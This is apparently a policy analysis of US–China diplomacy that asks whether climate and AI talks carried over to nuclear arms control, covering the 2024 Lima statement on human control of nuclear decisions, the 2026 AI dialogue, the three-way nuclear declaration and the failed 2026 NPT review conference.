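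There was even less progress on strategic nuclear arms. The two governments held no negotiations on limiting their arsenals, and by the time Obama left office they had not agreed even to warn each other of ballistic missile launches. The United States made launch warnings a priority in November 2014, and the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) listed them as a priority again ten months later. Lawrence and colleagues describe China as wary of the idea, although it had accepted a similar arrangement with Russia in 2009.

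Nuclear security cooperation had the same limit. The Belfer Center's *Towards Deeper U.S.-China Nuclear Security Cooperation* credits the two countries with progress in every area except the military one. China risked little by training guards for civilian nuclear sites, but much more by revealing how its forces operated, because its arsenal was small and relied partly on secrecy for protection. Xi's good conduct on emissions gave American officials little information about how he would behave on missiles, and Chinese generals can't have learned much from American conduct on emissions either.

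### An oasis in a desert

The United States stayed out of climate diplomacy for most of Trump's first term. When President Joe Biden took office in 2021, Kerry became climate envoy and Xie returned as his counterpart. The administration wanted to keep climate separate from its disputes with China over trade, human rights and the origins of Covid-19.

Wang Yi rejected this in a video call with Kerry on 1 September 2021. According to *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry* (2021), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Wang said that the Americans wanted climate cooperation to be an "oasis", but that an oasis surrounded by deserts would sooner or later become desert too. He also told the United States to respond to China's lists of demands about the wider relationship. Shi argues in *Climate crisis*, a 2021 newspaper analysis, that China saw climate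 as part of a grand bargain, but Kerry's remit was too narrow for him to offer anything in return.

Wang's remark was partly a forecast and partly a threat, since Beijing could decide whether it came true. But Kerry and Xie still issued another joint declaration at the Glasgow climate conference ten weeks later, and China did not suspend the talks until Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022.

The talks recovered as relations improved. Kerry and Xie met at Sunnylands in early November 2023, and on 14 November the two governments published the Sunnylands statement. They backed a global goal of tripling renewable energy capacity by 2030, promised that their 2035 climate targets would cover all greenhouse gases, including methane, and set up a working group. The next day, Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed to hold talks on AI, reopen military channels and cooperate against illegal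 drugs.

The climate negotiators had finished their text before the presidents agreed to discuss AI, so the AI talks cannot have produced it. The climate statement probably did not produce the AI talks either, because the two governments were already preparing for a summit, and Kerry and the American secretaries of state, the Treasury and commerce had all visited Beijing that summer. Xie and Kerry left their posts within four months of the statement.

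### What the case suggests for AI talks

If AI talks work like the climate partnership, their clearest effects will be on other AI diplomacy. Stern and Xie's wording reached the Paris Agreement because nearly 200 governments were already negotiating on the same subject and needed a compromise. American and Chinese officials who agreed on a definition of an AI incident could similarly influence the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but they would have much less to offer negotiators working on nuclear warheads or virus samples.

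The AI talks also lack anyone like Stern and Xie, who had known each other for nearly five years before they began work on the 2014 announcement. The Treasury secretary has already taken over as the lead American negotiator on AI. Whenever the American negotiator changes, the Chinese side has to work out whether the new person speaks for the president, which Stern says was also China's main question about him in 2009.

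Changes of government are a bigger problem. Soon after the 2014 announcement, the political scientist David Victor asked whether it was "an Obama climate agreement or a US climate agreement". In 2017, President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. When Kerry returned in 2021, Beijing seriously questioned whether any American climate commitment would last, according to the Asia Society. The Paris rules at least delayed the formal American exit by several years, but a future president could end the AI dialogue simply by not sending anyone.

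The comparison has limits because AI is much more closely tied than climate to military power and trade. Neither government thought that publishing an emissions target would give the other a military advantage. AI talks may therefore lead more naturally to military subjects, but disputes over chips or hacking are also more likely to disrupt them. Because the AI dialogue is public, either side can also cancel it as a protest, which was not possible with the secret talks of 2014.

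Launch warnings would be a good test of whether AI talks do more than climate talks did to encourage cooperation on other issues. The United States repeatedly asked China for them when climate cooperation was at its strongest, and China declined. If China agreed to them after serious AI talks, and the negotiators drew on the AI incident channel to design the arrangement, that would be fairly strong evidence that AI diplomacy can achieve something climate diplomacy could not.

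## What has carried over from US–China talks on AI to nuclear weapons?

The climate partnership never changed China's position on nuclear arms. US–China talks on AI have done slightly better. They probably helped to produce one nuclear understanding, a sentence about keeping the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, which Biden and Xi endorsed in Lima, Peru, in November 2024. Neither government had to change its plans to agree to it. Two years later, China, Russia and the United States promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, which could matter more, but there is little sign that the AI talks contributed to it.

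### From San Francisco to Lima

American officials wanted a Chinese promise on nuclear launches before the two countries had held any talks on AI. The American, British and French governments had promised in 2022 to keep humans involved in nuclear decisions, and American officials hoped that China and Russia would follow. A few days before Biden and Xi met near San Francisco in November 2023, the South China Morning Post reported that the two presidents were about to pledge to keep AI out of the control of nuclear warheads. They made no such pledge, and agreed only that their governments would hold talks about the risks of advanced AI.

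American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team, and Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese one. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology, and the two sides issued no joint statement. American arms control officials were separately seeking a commitment on nuclear weapons. On 2 May, Paul Dean of the State Department had publicly urged China and Russia to declare that only humans would ever decide to use them.

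China and the United States also co-sponsored each other's resolutions on AI at the UN General Assembly. The American one, adopted in March 2024, was about safe and trustworthy AI, and the Chinese one, that July, was about helping poorer countries build AI skills. Neither dealt with weapons. The Geneva meeting can't have produced China's support for the American resolution, which passed two months earlier. Both countries' support seems more likely to have come from the calmer relations that followed the San Francisco summit. But in July 2024 China also suspended its arms control talks with the United States over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

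At their last meeting as presidents, in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. They also agreed that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The Chinese government's summary made the same points. NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) notes that China had never made this statement before. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters it was an important first step for the two nuclear powers in dealing with a long-term strategic risk.

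Little is public about how the two sides arrived at the wording. The best clue is its placement in the White House's account, which discusses nuclear launch decisions in a paragraph that begins by crediting a "candid and constructive dialogue on AI" and the UN resolutions. It covers military contacts separately, in a paragraph that also includes work against illegal drugs. American officials therefore saw the promise as a product of AI diplomacy, or at least found it convenient to present it that way.

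### What the Lima sentence covers

The sentence does not mention AI, and would rule out an old-fashioned automatic trigger as much as a language model. But it covers only one moment in a long process.

| Stage | What AI could do | Does the Lima sentence apply? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warning | Interpret radar and satellite data and estimate whether an attack is under way | No |
| Advice | Summarise intelligence, predict the rival's next move, recommend a response | No |
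| Planning | Match weapons to targets and prepare options for the leader | No |
| Decision | Choose whether to use nuclear weapons | Yes |
| Execution | Pass on the order and direct the weapons | Unclear |

The stages before a launch decision can largely determine it. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Suppose a modern system gave an officer the same warning with a detailed explanation, a 98% confidence score and no record of mistakes. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and the leader would have only part of that time to decide. The government would be keeping its promise of human control because the leader would still make the decision, but that control might amount to little more than approving the system's recommendation.

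The American, British and French promise of 2022 was broader, covering all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, including warning and transmission. China may have preferred the narrower wording because its own warning system is changing. The US Defense Department has said for several years that China is moving towards being able to fire back after detecting an attack but before the missiles land. China would then have to process warning data very quickly, and its commanders may not want to rule out any tool that helps.

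The presidents also did not say how either side would verify the other's promise. Inspectors would have to examine a nuclear state's most secret communications, and engineers could change the software the day after the inspectors left. Neither government has proposed such inspections. "Human control" also has no agreed definition, so the two militaries could sincerely understand the promise in quite different ways.

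### The talks resume in 2026

Neither government featured AI prominently among the results of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, two years after the Geneva meeting. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers Iran, North Korea, rare earths, 200 Boeing aircraft and poultry, but not AI. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, also left AI out of his briefing, which listed eight fields in which the two countries would increase their exchanges, including military relations and public health (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings*, 2026). Four days later, in response to a question, ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed that the presidents had agreed on government talks about AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

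Both governments described the main result as a "constructive" relationship "of strategic stability". In arms control, strategic stability usually means that neither side could gain by striking first. Wang instead used it to mean a relationship with more cooperation, limits on competition, manageable differences and lasting peace, and did not mention either country's nuclear forces. Counting the phrase as nuclear diplomacy would therefore be a mistake, at least until the two governments apply it to nuclear weapons.

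The officials who handled trade also helped shape the AI dialogue in September. Before Xi's state visit, Treasury Secretary Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, where, according to Lonergan, American officials proposed a dialogue through which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. The presidents then endorsed a dialogue and an incident channel. According to Berkowitz, the White House said that both sides had agreed to use Trump's term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text does not use it.

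Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the AI dialogue as the seventh of eight results. After the list, it reports that the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on military crisis communication "as soon as possible". The text does not connect this memorandum to the AI dialogue.

In September, Chinese officials did return to the theme of the 2024 Lima statement. Their account of the summit, which Lonergan quotes, includes the principle that "AI must be kept under human control", which Lonergan sees as similar to the 2024 statement. The similarity is fairly weak, because the new principle applies to all AI but doesn't specify who may make which decisions, and it no longer mentions nuclear weapons.

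The plans for the next round, due in November, did not refer to them either. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account run by Chinese state television, previewed that round in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US and China discuss in their AI dialogue in November?"). A person close to the Chinese negotiators told the account that time had been very short in September, so the two sides had left the specifics for November. The article predicted that they would discuss how to grade AI risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control, and which incidents each government should report and how quickly. It also called for more countries to have a say.

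Bessent gave an overlapping list in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command of this technology", and to set up the channel for serious incidents. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". That could include a military misunderstanding, but his examples were about models and their developers.

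It is unclear whether the November round took place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that it was still due on 17 November, and neither Bessent's account of the Shenzhen summit two days later nor the Chinese one mentions a separate session between officials. Bessent had said the presidents' meeting would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may be counting that meeting as the exchange they promised.

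### Two accounts of human control in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and Bessent described their agreement on military AI to CNBC the next day. AsiaOne quotes two versions of the agreement's rule from that interview. In one, humans must take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in the other, no "major military operation" may begin without a human.

The first rule would require a person to take part each time an automatic gun shot down an incoming drone. The second would let machines make many smaller decisions, including lethal ones, as long as someone had approved the wider operation. A nuclear strike would count as major on any reading, so both rules include something close to the Lima promise, but Bessent did not make that connection.

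The Chinese account contains neither version. *Xi meets Trump* (Xiong, 2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against the security risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. The account does not mention military decisions, and it presents the remark as Xi's own view. It uses "agreed" for drawing up an action plan for the whole relationship, so the Chinese drafters could have used the word for AI but did not.

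| Occasion | What humans must control | Nuclear weapons mentioned? | Whose account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lima, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes | Both governments |
| Washington, September 2026 | AI in general | No | China |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Any military decisions", or major operations | No | Bessent |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | AI in general | No | China |

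Bessent may have turned a general remark by Xi into a military commitment, or the presidents may have agreed on something that Beijing preferred not to publish. Either way, an American official could not rely on Bessent's account in a dispute with a Chinese counterpart, who could point to the Chinese text. Lima is still the only time both governments have publicly endorsed the same rule, and that rule is narrower than the one Bessent described.

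### Three presidents and a promise of nuclear talks

On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi also met President Vladimir Putin for a little over an hour, in the three countries' first summit. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) has four short points. The first three concern UN reform, the supply of petroleum products and state officials' immunity from the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the presidents repeat that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promise "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons".

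Reagan and Gorbachev adopted the sentence about nuclear war in 1985, and the leaders of all five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT repeated it in January 2022, a few weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The promise of three-way talks is newer and more interesting, because China had refused for years to join American and Russian negotiations on nuclear arms. But the declaration includes no date or list of subjects for the talks, and no indication of who will lead them. AP's *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) reported that evening that the United States had not yet released the document.

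The presidents also seem to have wanted different things. Trump spoke of reducing the number of nuclear weapons in the world and has said he wants a modernised successor to New START that includes China. The declaration refers only to reducing risks, which would not require China to limit anything. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. Beijing therefore has little reason to accept limits now, and could discuss risks for a long time without getting any closer to accepting them.

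Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, thought the meeting could at best begin a process leading to sustained talks. "We need more than diplomatic theater and photo opportunities", he told AP. In early December the declaration was barely two weeks old, so the lack of a visible first session meant little. A better sign will be whether the three governments name negotiators in the next few months.

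### Did the AI talks contribute?

The case for carry-over is strongest for the Lima statement. It came after the Geneva talks, the White House presented it as building on them, and American arms control officials had sought such a promise without success. It also came four months after China suspended the talks where such a promise would normally be made. The calmer relations of 2024 do not easily explain why China made a nuclear promise that November, because they had not kept those talks going.

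AI diplomacy is a plausible explanation for the promise. By making it under the heading of AI, Beijing could offer some reassurance about nuclear weapons without reopening arms control talks, backing down over Taiwan or discussing the size of its arsenal. Neither leader had to trust the other more than before. The carry-over was limited, because the AI talks gave the two governments another setting for an idea that had already existed in nuclear policy for two years.

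The overlap in people is harder to judge. Chhabra and Center worked on technology, and Yang's department dealt with the United States in general, so neither delegation's leaders were arms control specialists. But the National Security Council handled both AI and nuclear weapons for Biden, and Sullivan, who explained the Lima statement to the press, oversaw the work on both. The AI talks could have influenced nuclear diplomacy through this shared White House office, but the overlap doesn't prove that they did. The same is true of Rice's role in climate and Ebola.

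Other countries offer a rough check on whether the AI talks mattered. Britain and France made a similar promise alongside the United States in 2022 without any AI talks, but they are allies and had little to lose. Russia is a closer comparison because Dean's request in May 2024 went to both Russia and China. China held AI talks with the United States that year and agreed by November, while Russia held none and did not agree. This is consistent with AI talks having helped, but the war in Ukraine had damaged US–Russian relations so badly that Russia might well have refused anyway.

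Lima was also Biden's last meeting with Xi. Both governments wanted a result to announce, and a promise that required no change of policy was easy to make. Something like this simpler explanation is surely partly right. The AI talks probably made the statement easier to reach, but it is quite possible that the two presidents would have found another way to make the promise.

The evidence suggests that the three-way nuclear dialogue of 2026 did not grow out of the AI talks, because Trump had wanted such a dialogue long before the AI talks restarted. His first administration pressed China to join arms negotiations with Russia in 2019 and 2020, and China refused. In February 2025, less than a month into his second term, Trump said he wanted to meet Xi and Putin to discuss cutting nuclear weapons and military budgets. This aim became more urgent when New START expired in February 2026. Trump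 and Xi did not agree to resume AI talks until May 2026.

In the remarks that AP and Xinhua quote, none of the presidents credited AI talks for the nuclear dialogue, and neither did Bessent in the CNBC interview. The declaration does not mention AI, although two of its three signatories had discussed human control of AI the same day. If officials had been carrying ideas from the AI talks to the nuclear talks, the sentence that China and the United States had already accepted in Lima would have been an obvious addition. Russia may have objected, but the omission at least suggests that whoever drafted the declaration was not working from the AI agenda.

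The most telling evidence is that Russia joined the same nuclear declaration as China without having an AI dialogue with the United States. AI talks with the United States therefore played no part in Russia's decision, and Trump's wish for a deal with both rivals explains their participation equally well.

The September military memorandum is a less certain case, since it and the AI incident channel are both meant for emergencies and the two governments announced them together. However, Wang had already included military relations, along with tourism and agriculture, in the exchanges that the presidents approved in May. The AI channel also came from Treasury and trade officials, while the memorandum is a matter for the armed forces. Unless the militaries borrow the AI channel's procedures or definitions, a general improvement in relations is enough to explain the memorandum.

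Chinese officials describe cooperation as depending on the wider relationship. In May Wang called Taiwan the most important issue between the two countries, one that "affects the entire relationship". Wang said the two sides could devote more energy to cooperation if Washington handled Taiwan properly, but that the whole relationship would be in jeopardy if it did not. On this view, AI talks and nuclear talks both depend on how Washington handles Taiwan. China suspended arms control talks over Taiwan in 2024. AI talks also lapsed that year, though nobody has shown that Taiwan was the reason for that too.

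### What the talks may be worth

AI talks could still reduce nuclear danger directly, even if they do little for nuclear negotiations. Lonergan argues for judging them as confidence-building measures, which may prevent accidental escalation. They would not slow AI development or change the balance of power. On this view, the lack of enforcement is not a serious objection, since hotlines have never had enforcement either. Both governments also have a reason to take part that does not depend on goodwill. Lonergan notes that a Chinese position paper warned as early as 2021 that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation.

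A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a useful model of how specific such a measure can be. Each country had to tell the other immediately about any accidental or unauthorised event that might lead to a nuclear detonation. They also had to report unidentified objects on their missile warning systems, and signs of interference with those systems, if either could create a risk of nuclear war. The list was clear enough for an officer on duty to apply. A comparable list for AI might include a model that escapes its developer's control and enters a military network, or a fault in software that interprets warning data. The US–China channel would then address some nuclear risks without negotiations over warheads.

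*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), from the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, argues for "a habit of talking". This is sensible, because officials who first meet during an emergency have to work out who is speaking for whom while events are moving. But the habit has to form among the people who would handle the emergency, and the record so far is poor. Foreign policy and national security officials ran the 2024 round, while trade and Treasury officials ran the 2026 round more than two years later. CBS News reports that analysts similarly hope the working groups from the September summit could stop disputes from escalating, although the summit itself brought no major breakthroughs.

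Some former American officials value the talks mainly for what they reveal about China. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes Jeannette Chu, once the export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, who said that talking lets Washington see where Chinese AI is heading and what has succeeded or failed. Chu also asked whether the United States wanted to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This is a respectable reason for Washington to attend, and it may help protect the talks from critics at home. But it is a bad basis for extending progress on AI to nuclear weapons, because Chinese officials who read such remarks have good reason to disclose less, and would be even more guarded about nuclear forces.

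The main argument against giving the talks much credit is that they have required so little of either side. The United States had already promised more than the Lima sentence contains, and there was no public sign that China planned to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch. In the costly-signal model, a promise that requires so little builds no trust. Trump also said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead in AI. The Yuyuan Tantian article went further than Washington on one point by calling for some constraint on a government that fails to report an incident, but neither government has adopted the idea.

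Even a promise that was easy to make can have some use. An American or Chinese officer who opposes an automated launch system can now cite their president's words, and a government that built one would have to explain itself if the news got out. These effects are probably small, and they depend on officials remembering a sentence from a previous administration.

A more practical weakness is that nobody seems to be responsible for the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons. EconoTimes points out that the two governments have not said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. If a faulty model disrupted a missile warning system, the alert might reach a Treasury or commerce official, who would have to find the right military officer before the leaders' half-hour ran out. The three-way nuclear dialogue could take up the problem instead, but the presidents did not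 include AI among its subjects.

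## Has AI helped or hindered talks among the parties to the nuclear treaty?

AI has made little difference to negotiations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty so far. At the treaty's review conference in New York in spring 2026, a call to keep nuclear weapons under human control had unusually broad support, but it was dropped from the draft after Russia objected. The conference then failed, mainly because of a dispute between the United States and Iran unrelated to AI. Many disarmament commitments were also cut from the draft, but not because of AI.

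### Why one objection can be enough

At each review conference, which lasts about four weeks, the NPT's 191 parties try to agree on an outcome document that assesses the past few years and sets out what states should do next. The document has no legal force, but governments quote it for decades. Non-nuclear states still hold the nuclear powers to the "unequivocal undertaking" in the 2000 document to eliminate their arsenals.

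The conference's rules allow a two-thirds vote on matters of substance once all efforts at consensus have failed. The parties have never adopted an outcome document that way, because the nuclear-weapon states would feel little commitment to a text they had voted against. Consensus means that no party formally objects, so one government can block the document. The president of the conference writes the drafts and can either withhold the last one or put it forward, which forces any objector to speak up in public.

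Drafting by consensus is slow. The United Nations' *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2026) transcribes a session of nearly three and a half hours on the afternoon of 18 May, in which delegates went through a draft paragraph by paragraph. They disagreed about whether "diplomatic" means could be changed to "peaceful" means. Egypt, speaking for the Arab states, pointed out that a sentence others wanted to amend came word for word from the treaty. Even the United Nations' *Chair's summary* (2024) of a preparatory session opens with a warning that the parties had not agreed to its language.

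The outcome document is also a single package. On the last day of the 2026 review conference, the United States proposed adopting the paragraphs on improving the review process as a separate decision. Japan supported this, but Russia rejected it and China said nobody could pick out part of the package. Wording that all the parties accept can therefore be lost because two of them disagree about something else, just as a sound agreement can be lost when negotiators tie it to a weak one.

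The parties last agreed on a full outcome document in 2010. The United States blocked the 2015 text over a proposed conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction, and Russia blocked the 2022 text over references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant that its troops had occupied. The treaty remains in force without one, and some diplomats argue that the failures matter little. The nuclear policy scholar Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, calls this argument "self-soothing", because a treaty also depends on its members' willingness to invest in it. I think that describes the risk correctly, though no party has yet left because of a failed conference.

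### What the five nuclear powers discuss among themselves

The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* dates the P5 process from 2007, but the five nuclear-weapon states held their first conference in London in September 2009, after the British government suggested that they discuss how to verify disarmament. They have taken turns chairing the process since. The five explain their nuclear doctrines to one another, meaning when and why they might use the weapons. Under Chinese leadership, they also compiled a glossary of nuclear terms, which they published in 2015. A glossary is useful because the five would need a shared definition of "human control" before they could promise it together.

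The best-known result of the process is the leaders' joint statement of January 2022 against nuclear war. The leaders also said they would strengthen their national measures against unauthorised or unintended use of nuclear weapons. Those measures could cover a fault in an AI system, but the statement does not mention AI.

The five nuclear-weapon states have published very little about any discussion of AI. When Paul Dean appealed to China and Russia in May 2024, he said a joint promise of human control from all five would be welcome, but they have never made one. According to RSIS, Russia told the UN in autumn 2025 that it was premature for the General Assembly to take up the subject before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it. If they had not discussed it by then, the P5 process had done little on AI in the three years since its Western members first promised human control.

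### From a Western working paper to a UN vote

The promise of human control began in nuclear diplomacy, in a working paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States for the 2022 review conference, more than a year before the first AI summit. The paper set out how responsible nuclear powers should behave, at a time when Russia was making nuclear threats over Ukraine. The Seoul summit on military AI repeated the paper's wording almost exactly in September 2024, two months before Biden and Xi endorsed their narrower version in Lima. By the overlap test, nuclear talks influenced AI talks here, while supporters of AI diplomacy usually hope for the reverse.

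In October 2025 Mexico, Austria and four other states proposed a resolution to turn these voluntary promises into a general expectation. The UN General Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23 on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), is not legally binding. It calls for "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems until states have eliminated the weapons. It also urges the nuclear-weapon states to publish policies saying that AI will not by itself start a decision to use nuclear weapons.

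None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. The five recognised by the NPT explained themselves as follows, in RSIS's summary.

| State | Earlier promise of human control | Vote | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France and the United Kingdom | 2022 working paper | Against | The text left out AI's possible benefits for command systems |
| United States | 2022 working paper and Lima statement | Against | The same |
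| China | Lima statement | Abstained | Similar to the Western reason |
| Russia | None | Against | The nuclear-weapon states should discuss the matter first |

India and Pakistan abstained, and Israel and North Korea voted against. Pakistan argued that the text overlooked risks outside command systems, as well as differences in how nuclear-armed states run those systems and what they disclose.

The three Western governments were right that the resolution leaves out those benefits. Its preamble mentions opportunities for AI, but only in disarmament work such as verification. That is still a rather weak reason to vote against something they had already promised. Their own paper covers actions "critical" to nuclear decisions, which leaves each government to judge what is critical. The resolution covers the whole command system and calls for voluntary reports on how governments apply the rule.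 RSIS suggests that the nuclear-weapon states wanted to avoid the expectations that even a non-binding text can create. They could support human control without wanting 118 other countries to define it.

On the same day, the Assembly adopted a broader resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Russia and the United States opposed both resolutions. Britain, China and France neither opposed the broader one nor abstained, so their objection to resolution 80/23 seems to have been about nuclear weapons specifically.

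The American position had more to do with AI. The United States had supported a similar resolution on military AI in 2024, but in 2025 its delegation warned of a path towards "a global governance regime" for the technology, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025). The delegation was explaining its position on the broader resolution, but the same worry may well have influenced its vote on the nuclear one. If so, this is a small example of a dispute over AI making agreement on nuclear weapons harder. It probably did not change the result, since Britain and France voted the same way without sharing the American hostility to UN rules on AI.

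AI diplomacy also helped the resolution a little, because the US–China talks gave non-nuclear states a useful precedent in the Lima statement. The resolution's preamble cites the statement and urges other states to make similar declarations. However, neither the United States nor China voted for the resolution.

The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for autumn 2026, but it is unclear whether states voted on a new text. The 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons made a similar appeal on 4 December 2026, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted their conference.

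### How the human-control wording disappeared

The General Assembly can outvote the nuclear powers, but a review conference needs their consent. The 2026 conference, which ran from 27 April to 22 May, was therefore a harder test of whether they would accept a common rule on AI. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a first draft and four revisions.

| Text | What it contained on AI and human control |
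| --- | --- |
| First draft | A call to maintain effective human control over nuclear weapons at all times |
| First revision, 13 May | Artificial intelligence added by name to a paragraph on risks from new technology |
| Second revision, debated on 18 May | "Full and effective" human control at all times, and steps to reduce AI risks |
| Third revision, shortly before the last day | Only "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" |
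| Final draft, 22 May | Discussions of risks and benefits, with nothing on human control |

Many states supported the wording in the first draft, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two*. Several wanted to go further and require the nuclear-weapon states to ensure human control over decisions on using nuclear weapons. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) lists Indonesia, Mexico, South Korea, Switzerland and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, among the supporters of some version of the idea. Cambodia stressed that no state could delegate the decision to an automated system. Russia objected to the reference as unnecessary.

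Commentators disagree about who was responsible for the deletion. InDepthNews (2026) writes that Russia alone opposed the AI language. Sethi and Samudra blame the nuclear-armed states in general, and suggest they want to keep human control as a "bargaining chip" for future negotiations.

The evidence for Russia's part is much stronger. Russia is the only state named as objecting in any of these accounts, and the other four nuclear-weapon states had each endorsed some form of human control. Sethi and Samudra infer a joint refusal partly from the earlier UN resolution, but its demands were stronger than those in the conference draft, so a government could consistently reject the resolution and accept the draft. They offer no direct evidence of a plan to use the issue in bargaining.

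Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* shows that the human-control wording was already gone from the third revision, so its deletion was not part of the last-minute effort to rescue the conference. InDepthNews, which says the wording was dropped from the final draft, is less reliable on the timing.

Some evidence suggests that the other nuclear powers were content to see the wording go. Its replacement refers to "risks and benefits", and the Western three had complained that resolution 80/23 left out the benefits. The American delegation also said it had been ready to accept the final draft, which contained no promise of human control. Since Russia had already objected, the others could let the wording be removed without taking a public position. Most likely, Russia's objection led to the deletion and the other four did little to prevent it.

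### Why the conference failed

The conference failed chiefly over Iran. The United States and Israel had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 and 2026. The American delegation insisted that the document criticise Iran's nuclear conduct, while Iran refused to be singled out and wanted the document to mention the attacks. On the last day, delegates had still not agreed on one paragraph, which included the line "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons".

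Viet decided not to put the draft forward. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that he called the Iran paragraph "a very important reason" for the impasse, though other sections also caused difficulties. European governments were unhappy that the draft no longer mentioned the occupied Ukrainian plant, and Japan and South Korea were unhappy that its paragraph on North Korea had been removed. Flatoff and Kimball attribute both omissions to apparent Russian objections.

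In none of these accounts did a government make its consent depend on AI. Elbahtimy thinks the many deletions left some of the treaty's traditional supporters indifferent to whether the final draft passed, and losing the human-control wording may have added slightly to their indifference. But even if Russia had accepted that paragraph, the conference would still have failed, and the paragraph would have been lost when Viet withheld the rest of the document.

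### Did AI give the parties something to agree on?

Human control should have been one of the easier subjects for the conference. The idea appealed to states that disagree about much else, including South Korea, which relies on American nuclear weapons for protection, and non-aligned countries that want rapid disarmament. Four of the five nuclear-weapon states had already accepted some version of it, and none of the five would have had to give up a warhead. This is where one would most expect AI to help the treaty's divided parties find common ground.

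The language on human control could have survived Russia's objection. The United States tried to remove language supporting the nuclear test ban treaty, but Flatoff and Kimball report that the vast majority of states resisted and kept it in. NPT documents have included support for the test ban for decades, and 38 states had endorsed a joint statement on it at the conference. Human control was a newer subject, and its supporters seem to have cared about it less. Broad support does not help much in a consensus negotiation if few governments are willing to delay other business for it.

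The timing also gives little support to the hope that US–China talks on AI will help the NPT. Trump and Xi agreed to restart those talks in Beijing midway through the conference. About a week later the human-control wording was gone, and neither government is known to have defended it. The two were no closer on nuclear diplomacy. China's director-general for disarmament, Sun Xiaobo, had told the conference on 29 April that China had "no interest" in the strategic stability talks that the United States was proposing. After the conference, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, also said that the conditions for a serious dialogue were lacking, according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026).

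Russia and China agreed to a three-way dialogue on nuclear risks in November. But it is hard to credit their change of position to agreement on AI, because the NPT conference was an unusually good opportunity for such agreement to help nuclear talks, and it didn't help there.

AI has been more useful as an argument for disarmament. Karim (2026), in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, reports a warning from the Mexican diplomat Braulio Fausto that fast AI systems could leave leaders less time to deliberate and defuse a crisis. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* describes AI as worsening an already dangerous arms race. These warnings give campaigners another reason to demand action, but no nuclear-armed state has changed its disarmament policy because of them.

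### Did AI take the place of disarmament?

Some non-nuclear states worry about the growing emphasis on "risk reduction", which consists largely of confidence-building measures. They fear that nuclear powers will offer to manage their weapons more safely instead of holding the disarmament talks that the NPT requires.

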